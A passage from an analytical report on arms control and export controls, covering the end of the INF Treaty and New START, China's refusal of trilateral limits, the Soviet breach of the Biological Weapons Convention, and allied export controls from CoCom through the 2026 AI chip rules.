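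China helps explain why the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. President Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw. Russian officials had also complained since 2007 that the treaty denied them missiles their neighbours could build, so the growth of China's missile force may have weakened both members' commitment.

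The same administration also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, and again cited Russian violations. Chinese missiles had nothing to do with that treaty, which suggests that the Russian missile alone might have been enough to make the United States leave the INF Treaty. China's missiles probably mattered more in persuading American officials that the INF Treaty wasn't worth saving, because even perfect Russian compliance would have left the United States without weapons that China had.

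*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia has since fired the Oreshnik, a missile of the kind the treaty banned, at Ukraine with conventional warheads and has deployed it to Belarus.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and required inspections and regular data exchanges. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

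New START could have continued informally after it expired, as SALT I did. President Putin offered to keep observing its main limits while the two governments worked on a new framework, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that includes China.

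The old treaty's limit on American warheads stayed the same however many China built. Haggag's institute finds that advocates of a larger American arsenal now want to put more warheads on existing missiles in response to China's deployments. Russia's suspension had already made the treaty less useful, since the United States could no longer inspect Russian bases. Putin's offer would still have kept the limit on warheads, but the American government preferred to be free of it. Kristensen and Korda add that the official figures on both countries' deployed forces, which outsiders relied on, are no longer available now that the treaty has ended.

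The table gives estimates for January 2026. The totals for the United States and Russia are SIPRI figures quoted in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). Kristensen and Korda give the Russian stockpile and the combined American and Russian share of the world's usable warheads. The American stockpile is calculated from those figures.

| | All warheads, including retired ones | Usable stockpile | Usable warheads for each Chinese one |
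|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,042 | about 3,700 | 6 |
| Russia | 5,420 | about 4,400 | 7 |
| China | about 620 | about 620 | 1 |

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, although it has not filled them all. But China's stockpile grew by only about 20 warheads in 2025, and even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will still be about a quarter the size of the American or Russian stockpile.

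### Why China refuses three-way limits

China's official objection is the size of this gap. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said that Trump wanted arms control negotiations among all three countries, as The New Voice of Ukraine reported in *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). On 16 October the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered that China's forces were not remotely on the scale of the other two countries' forces. She said that asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to 孟's *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (2026). Li said the same day that the country with the largest arsenal should make drastic cuts.

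The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but mentions no limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the statement sets no timetable either. Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. He may have been signalling a change, but he was also hosting a summit, and his officials had stated the condition only five weeks earlier. By early December no negotiations had started.

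A limit that the United States, Russia and China would all accept is hard to design. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces. A freeze would hold China to about one usable warhead for every six American ones, a worse ratio than the three to five that Japan rejected. A common ceiling at New START's level of 1,550 deployed warheads would suit China better, since it may have no more than 34 deployed and could add some 1,500. But the United States would then be agreeing to a huge Chinese build-up and would face two rivals with 3,100 deployed warheads between them. Egel and Vaynman warn that a bargain acceptable to two of the three may be unacceptable to the other.

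Verification is also riskier for the smaller side. If inspectors learned where some of Russia's warheads are, Russia would still have thousands of others. A country with 620 warheads, most of them in storage, has more to fear from revealing their locations. Stalin had a similar fear in 1946.

### Parity or principle

One explanation for China's record is that it rejects any limit that would freeze it in an inferior position and waits until it has caught up. Some writers on AI apply the same explanation to that technology. The nuclear dates fit, since China opposed the 1963 treaty just before its first test and signed a full test ban just after its last. France did much the same without China's doctrine, which suggests that being behind mattered more than what either government said about it. The Soviet Union also refused a freeze in 1964 and began negotiating five years later, when it had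 nearly caught up. Mao's phrase "at this stage" allows for a similar change.

China says it objects on principle. It has called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons since 1963 and has promised since 1964 never to use them first. It argues that the countries with the largest arsenals created the danger and should reduce it before asking anything of others. Its language has stayed consistent, but its conditions for joining reductions have changed. In 1982 China told the United Nations that it would join if the two superpowers stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. The two then had more than 50,000 warheads in total, and today they have about 10,500. China can reply that they never stopped improving their weapons. Even so, it did not enter negotiations after they had cut their arsenals by four fifths, and in recent years it has expanded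 its own. Dodge uses this history to argue that American restraint does not produce restraint in others.

Some of the evidence fits neither account well. China gave up testing after 45 explosions, when the United States had carried out 1,030 and the Soviet Union 715, so it did not insist on equality in testing. It does not seem to be asking for equal numbers of weapons now, either. Trump said in November that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If he described the offer accurately, and the cut came from the usable stockpile, the United States would keep about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's present total.

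China may therefore want enough weapons to be sure that some would survive an attack, and may become readier to bargain once it has them. Kristensen and Korda think that China's new practice of keeping a few warheads on missiles and the early-warning system it is developing are meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate. China could have enough weapons for this decades before it matches the American stockpile. That would count as parity in the sense used here if the United States could no longer get better terms by being ahead.

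Trachtenberg argues that China is building up to displace the United States as the leading power, so it has no reason to accept limits at any level. If he is right, China will keep refusing limits even after it feels secure, but nobody can check that yet. The Soviet Union also wanted to displace the United States, and it still signed SALT I. China's record supports the narrower prediction that it will probably reject a ceiling that locks in its present share but might accept one that lets it finish its build-up. An agreement would then be easier to sign later but less useful, because the build-up it was meant to prevent would already have happened.

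### The treaties by the five questions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has two rows in the table because its non-nuclear members behaved differently from one another. The last row covers American proposals since 2020 to include China in arms limits with Russia.

| Agreement | Who led, and by what measure | What each side conceded | Did the gap close? | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
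| Limited Test Ban, 1963: France and China | The three signatories, in tests and underground methods | The signatories gave up tests in the air; France and China conceded nothing | Partly, in the ability to test underground | Never concluded with France or China, which later observed its main rule | Protests over fallout, distrust of the signatories |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | United States and Russia, in number of tests | All gave up testing | Yes, in the ability to build modern weapons; not in number of tests | Kept informally, though the United States accuses China of testing | End of the Cold War, pressure from non-nuclear states |
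| Non-Proliferation Treaty: Germany and Japan | The five recognised powers, in weapons | Non-nuclear members gave up the bomb; the five promised disarmament and civilian technology | Yes, in the ability to build a bomb; not in weapons | Kept | American protection, domestic opposition to the bomb |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: North Korea | As above | As above | Yes, in the ability to build a bomb, by 2006 | Broken in secret, then ended by notice, 2003 | Loss of allies, hostility with the United States |
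| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union, in number of missiles | Both gave up the whole class; the Soviet Union destroyed more | Yes, through equal limits of zero; China grew outside the treaty | Broken in secret by Russia, according to the United States and NATO; ended by American notice, 2019 | An administration sceptical of treaties |
| New START, 2010 | Neither, in deployed strategic warheads | Both accepted a common ceiling and inspections | Already closed between the parties; not with China | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 | War in Ukraine, growth of China's arsenal |
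| Three-way limits, 2020 to 2026 | United States and Russia, in warheads | Nothing | No, in warheads; China leads in land-based launchers | Never concluded | Chinese doctrine and secrecy, disputes over Taiwan |

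## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, after the United States had given up its own biological weapons. At the time, the Soviet Union was expanding the kind of programme the convention banned, and it hid the work for almost twenty years. France and China, by contrast, stayed out of test bans that they did not intend to observe. The convention is still in force and still has no inspectors.

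### What the United States gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon's government announced that it would end the American offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed the stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

The American programme was advanced. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale (*Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology). Leitenberg finds that almost every line of research in the later Soviet programme had a visible American forerunner. Nobody can measure the American lead exactly, because so little is known about what the Soviet Union had in 1969. But Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet programme had stagnated by the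 end of the 1960s and that Soviet biology was far behind the West's.

Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons and his officials saw little military use for biological ones. They may also have feared that hostile poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". A ban would favour countries that already had nuclear weapons by denying others a cheaper substitute.

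Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme before the treaty existed and asked for nothing in return. Spaniel's bargain depends on continuing concessions, but the United States had none left to make. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could threaten only to restart a programme it did not want.

### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which negotiators had always handled together with chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers settled the final text. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons but allows work for protective and peaceful purposes. Leitenberg notes that the superpowers removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft.

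A government that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments could use satellites to count missile silos for SALT I, but satellites were little help here because a laboratory that studies a disease to prevent it can look much like one that studies it for use in war.

### The hidden programme

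The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg dates the Communist Party leadership's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, about four months before the treaty opened for signature. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. By either account, Soviet leaders already planned to break the treaty when they signed it.

The Soviet Union spread the work across the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new, nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven were standby plants, which could begin large-scale production if the leadership expected a major war. Officials guarded the programme even more closely than the nuclear one because nuclear weapons, unlike biological ones, were legal.

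In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980 and got the same story, which some American scientists found plausible. The argument over whether the outbreak showed that the Soviet Union was violating the convention lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time, said that military work had caused it. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

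Western governments learned the programme's true size only from defectors. The first, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. American and British officials protested to the Soviet government in March 1990 and raised the matter as many as fifteen times over the next year and a half. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

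Yeltsin admitted in 1992, under American pressure, that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it but left the officials who ran it in their jobs. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military biological facilities, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on arranging the visits until the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Western aid did open up the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which had turned to civilian work. Zilinskas reports that under President Putin, senior officials went back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive.

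### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The evidence is much better on what the Soviet Union built than on why it built it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who together wrote the fullest history of the programme, relied mainly on interviews and memoirs from Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to know what the leadership discussed. Zilinskas says all Soviet documents from the time of the decision remain secret. The party papers that Leitenberg uses date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

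Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. The FBI and the U.S. Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. Soviet leaders were deciding on their own programme at that time.

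The Bangor Daily News article *Book Details Soviet Plans for Germ Warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their history that the deception may have led the Soviet Union to expand one part of its programme. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true. He points out that the party papers never mention the deception, but they begin fifteen years after the decision, so they are weak evidence about it. His interviews with former officials and senior scientists are better evidence, though they depend on old memories.

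Soviet biologists told interviewers that they had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some took them for a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, even if many officers and officials did not. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could always suppose that the work had moved to universities and companies, and without inspections the United States had no good way to prove otherwise.

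This suspicion can't explain why the Soviet programme lasted so long. Soviet intelligence never found an American offensive programme after 1971, yet the Soviet one continued for another two decades.

Advances in biology gave influential people a reason to want the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that genetic engineering would leave Soviet science hopelessly behind. He reportedly wrote to the party leadership in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new methods to weapons. Pasechnik, who described this memorandum, had only heard about it from friends. Ovchinnikov is also supposed to have said that nobody would fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal, but almost all the former weapons scientists he interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the main promoter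 of the new programme. Several thought he cared more about his own influence and money for biology than about weapons.

Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since 1954. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought nuclear weapons made his work unnecessary, and genetic engineering gave him an argument against them. The General Staff also routinely copied American military technology. In the early 1970s it believed the United States was ahead in most important weapons, and it would have expected the Americans to use their lead in biology as well.

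Brezhnev took little interest in military planning and left most of it to the defence ministry. Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev may have welcomed the programme as a way to reassure opponents of better relations with the United States. As in Japan in 1934, a group inside the state gained from a policy of doubtful value to the country. Smirnov's group did not need to win a public argument, however, because hardly anyone knew there was a decision to make.

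The programme was also easy to hide. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the programme's institutes and plants worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a supposedly ordinary pharmaceutical business. In 1974 the government issued a second decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the same kinds of expertise a legitimate purpose.

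The Soviet Union faced little penalty for being caught. After Sverdlovsk, the United States did not take a complaint to the Security Council. In 1990 and 1991, the United States and Britain pressed Gorbachev in private, when they wanted his cooperation on German reunification and arms cuts. In Fearon's example, detecting and answering cheating takes less than four years. Here, the first well-placed defector arrived more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and the two governments responded with a series of protests.

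Ovchinnikov's and Smirnov's ambitions probably best explain why the programme grew when it did. It lasted partly because it was easy to hide and the penalties were weak, but those conditions can't be the whole cause, since many other countries could have hidden such work and apparently did not try.

### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union planned to break its promise while it was still behind, and partly because it was behind. The commitment problem would predict that it would wait until it had caught up. The treaty did not limit the American lead in basic biology, which Soviet scientists cited when they argued for the programme. After the Americans stopped, the Soviet Union overtook them in biological weapons, but it could not use a secret arsenal to demand better terms or deter an attack.

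R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses the case to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It says the treaty held back the countries that complied while the Soviet Union secretly built weapons, and concludes that the side that defects gains an edge. The essay is right that a ban nobody can check favours a country that cheats. But it wrongly says that the Soviet Union began its secret work immediately after signing. By then the programme was decades old and its expansion had already been approved. The treaty also did little to hold back the United States, because Nixon had ended the American programme more than two years earlier for his own reasons.

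The programme's military advantage is also doubtful. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet weapons could have reached any part of the United States except Alaska, so their likely targets were in Europe and China. In 1990 the stockpile still consisted of older types, despite almost two decades of genetic research. The weapons might still have mattered in a European war. The same deception would also have harmed the United States far more if it had involved a technology the country badly wanted for itself.

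That lack of demand also helps explain why the treaty survived. It has the same exit clause as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Soviet violation would have given the United States a strong case for using it. Leaving, however, would only have freed the United States to build weapons it did not want, while weakening the ban on everyone else. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many feared. But Iraq and South Africa ran secret programmes, and many of the countries that complied may never have wanted the weapons.

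### The search for inspections

In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol on compliance. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft that would have made governments declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected the draft that July, and the talks then collapsed. American officials said the draft would not catch cheats but would expose the country's biological defences and its companies' secrets.

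The Soviet case partly supports the first objection, since a government willing to lie about Biopreparat could also have left its worst sites off a list. Inspectors might still have asked awkward questions about the standby plants, and the power to investigate would have been useful after Sverdlovsk. Protecting American secrets also had a drawback. When *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001 that the United States had secret defensive projects, which some experts thought came close to breaking the treaty, other governments had no inspectors to reassure them.

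Members formally returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). All of this remains provisional until they accept the whole document.

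The draft would set up one body to advise on science and another to promote peaceful cooperation. It would not create an inspectorate, but a further group would go on discussing verification. Even the scope of that discussion has been disputed, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions, and Russia wants members to consider its proposal on declaring military laboratories abroad. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as another deep dispute, because some countries want easier access to biological technology and others insist on their right to refuse it.

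The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish a report for the treaty's 2027 review conference. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, had warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". In a message to the opening meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty, which now has 189 members, still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

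### Coding the treaty and the protocol

The table lists the treaty as broken in secret because the Soviet Union overtook the United States while violating it. Russia admitted the violation in 1992, but the treaty's terms did not change.

| Agreement | Who led, and by what measure | What each side conceded | Did the gap close? | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972: United States and Soviet Union | United States, in biology and probably in weapons | The United States had already given up its weapons; the Soviet Union promised to do the same | Yes, in weapons, because the United States stopped and the Soviet Union expanded; not in biology | Broken in secret by the Soviet Union; still in force | Scientists' and generals' ambitions, suspicion of the United States, easy concealment, weak penalties |
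| Compliance protocol, 1995 to 2001 | United States, in biotechnology | Nothing | No | Never concluded | Doubts that inspections would work, protection of company secrets and biological defences |

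## Export controls among allies, from CoCom to AI chips

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western limits on selling it computers and machine tools did not require its consent, because the suppliers agreed on the limits among themselves.

Export controls among allies can weaken when the target learns to make the goods itself, or when the leading supplier's partners catch up with it. If only one country can make a machine, its own ban is enough. Once five can make it, any one of them can supply the target, and the four that hold back then lose sales without keeping the machine from the target. Partners that catch up also need less from the leader, so they have less reason to do as it asks.

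### How CoCom worked

The United States and its main West European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, in Paris in late 1949. Japan joined in 1952, and the committee eventually had 17 members. Members kept three lists of goods that they would not freely sell to communist countries: weapons, atomic energy goods, and industrial goods that also had military uses. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing laws.

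CoCom's members had to agree unanimously to add an item to a list or to make an exception that let a company sell a listed item to a particular buyer. For less sensitive goods, governments could approve sales themselves and tell the others. The United States could therefore block its partners' most important sales, but it could not lengthen the lists without their consent. CoCom had no inspectors and no power to punish anyone.

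American strength made up for this at first. Western Europe depended on American aid, and under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold embargoed goods could lose it. As Europe recovered, the threat became less effective. In 1954 the members cut the lists by roughly half, largely because Britain wanted more trade. In 1957 Britain stopped applying stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union, and other members followed.

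Like its partners, the United States helped loosen the rules. By the late 1970s it was requesting more exceptions than any other member, because its companies wanted to sell computers. It changed course after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and CoCom then largely stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

Two disputes over pipelines, twenty years apart, show how far the second gap had closed. In late 1962 the United States asked its NATO allies to stop selling large steel pipe to the Soviet Union. Britain refused, but West Germany made its steel companies abandon contracts they had already signed.

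In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a new pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to build the compressor stations, using turbines with rotors designed by the American company General Electric. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made American designs under licence.

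This time West Germany sided with Britain, France and Italy against the United States. None of the pipeline equipment was on CoCom's lists, so the Europeans had broken no promise. They also pointed out that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies to obey the American order. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and the first shipment left in late August. The United States retaliated by cutting off American supplies to companies that had shipped goods.

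Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He said the allies had reached an understanding in return to study East-West trade, but France immediately said it had not joined. Gas reached France through the pipeline in early 1984. The American position was weak partly because General Electric had licensed a French company to make the rotors, so the United States no longer controlled the one part the project could not do without.

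### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell a Leningrad shipyard four computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom restricted. The contract was worth about $17 million. The machines could shape large ship propellers by moving along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. To get a Japanese licence, Toshiba Machine described the goods as simpler two-axis machines that CoCom did not restrict. It delivered the nine-axis machines in 1982 and 1983.

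An employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denials. The story became public only in the spring of 1987, when American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines.

Japan's penalties were light. It barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and in 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000) and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned. A 1988 American law was harsher. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and barred both parent companies from American government contracts. But by then, punishing Japan's electronics industry would also hurt America's, and American manufacturers that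 relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied for exemptions and got them.

It is unclear how much the sale helped the Soviet navy. Quieter Soviet submarines had appeared in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and an American spy ring had already told the Soviets how easily the United States could track their older ones. Norwegian police also found that companies in other CoCom countries, including France, had been selling advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union for years.

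Japan had become the world's largest producer of machine tools by about the time of the sale, so the case fits the idea that discipline weakens as partners catch up. It differs from the 1982 pipeline dispute, however, because a company lied to its own government about goods that were on the control list, whereas in 1982 governments openly defied the United States over goods they had never agreed to control. Japan responded to the Toshiba case by strengthening its export law, so a partner that had caught up was still willing to repair the regime.

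### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom ended because the Soviet bloc, its main target, collapsed. Its members sharply shortened its export control lists in 1990 and 1991 and closed the committee on 31 March 1994. In December 1995 they agreed with several other countries, including Russia, on a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. It now has 42 members, not including China.

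Wassenaar's members also agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to allow a sale. A government that refuses a licence tells the others. If another member then approves essentially the same sale of a sensitive item, it must report the approval, normally within 60 days, but the others cannot block the sale. The arrangement names no target and aims only to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related technology.

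Once the Soviet threat had gone, the former CoCom partners had little reason to keep letting the United States veto their exports. Wassenaar's consensus rule later caused trouble because it let Russia veto additions to the control lists. Since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Western members have increasingly controlled new technologies through parallel national rules instead.

### Chips and the machines that make them

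The United States introduced new controls on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022, without its allies. The rules, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or equipment for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips.

Some of the restrictions apply to foreign companies that use American technology, much as Reagan's June 1982 order did. They have worked better than his because almost every advanced chip factory in the world uses American machines and software. A factory that defied the rules could lose supplies it could not quickly replace.

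But the United States does not make every important machine. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Japanese companies are strong in several other steps of chipmaking. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached a wider understanding, which they never published. The Japanese and Dutch rules that followed did not name China. Japan put controls on 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and in September the Netherlands began requiring export licences for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines.

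Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up quickly. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first quarter of 2024. The partners have still not fully matched the American rules. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), bills in the Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to do so. Such pressure could work as long as Dutch and Japanese machines contain American parts, but it would also give their makers a reason to design those parts out, which would weaken American leverage in future.

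### The H200 and the rule of November 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is powerful, but the United States still keeps Nvidia's best chips from China. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that it later approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the American government collected a 25% tariff on them.

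China then held back because, according to the Fudan analysis, the detour raised fears of tampering and China did not want to build critical computing on a supply it considered insecure. By May the United States had issued licences, but reportedly no H200s had arrived. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping and had no current plans to resume.

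The day before, the United States had tightened its controls elsewhere. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres, which the older rules on physical exports did not cover. The new rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. That threshold equals about 760 H200s, based on the figure in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Nvidia's published specifications. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers.

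BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is odd because BIS itself issued it. A dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, may explain this. The treasury secretary had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

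### How far behind China is in chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, as reported in 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. By these figures, the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The United States has acquired 72% of the computing power added since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. Epoch relies mainly on customs records and on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so it may undercount chips made entirely in China.

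Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a much higher Chinese figure from the engineer Wu Hequan, who puts China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%. He seems to be counting computing of every kind, which would explain most of the difference. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the largest American one.

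Smuggling adds to China's supply of AI chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that smuggled AI chips could explain the difference, though mismatched trade records can have innocent causes.

Chinese production is harder to measure. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but he was defending the controls and had reason to choose a low number. Market shares give a better idea of the trend. Chinese designs made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments within China in 2025, according to the Fudan analysis. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that the share had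 passed 50% by July 2026. However, the Chinese share can rise without any increase in Chinese production. If Chinese companies sell 40 chips and Nvidia's sales fall from 60 to 40, the Chinese share rises from 40% to 50%.

### The Busan truce

In 2025 China used its own lead in refining rare earths, a group of metals that car, weapon and chip makers need. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April it began requiring export licences for several of these metals, in retaliation for American tariffs. In late September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least half owned by them, a measure known as the Affiliates Rule. On 9 October China announced much wider controls, which covered even some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

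Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American version of the terms. China suspended its October controls and promised general licences that would in practice remove the earlier controls for American users. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025 and lowered some tariffs. It did not suspend its basic controls on advanced chips, and the H200 decision was a separate, later step.

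So each side gave up its newest measure but kept the older ones, and China's older licensing system remained a source of pressure. In May 2026, *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026) listed rare earth bottlenecks among the unresolved issues. In September, the White House was still working to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

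Neither government hurried to renew the trade truce. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that there was no rush because "things are stable", and at their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi extended it by only two months. The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026). China announced on 9 November that its rare earth controls would stay suspended until the same date (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also kept its measures against some American companies on hold, but warned that it might adjust its tariffs if the United States imposed new ones to replace those that courts had struck down (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026).

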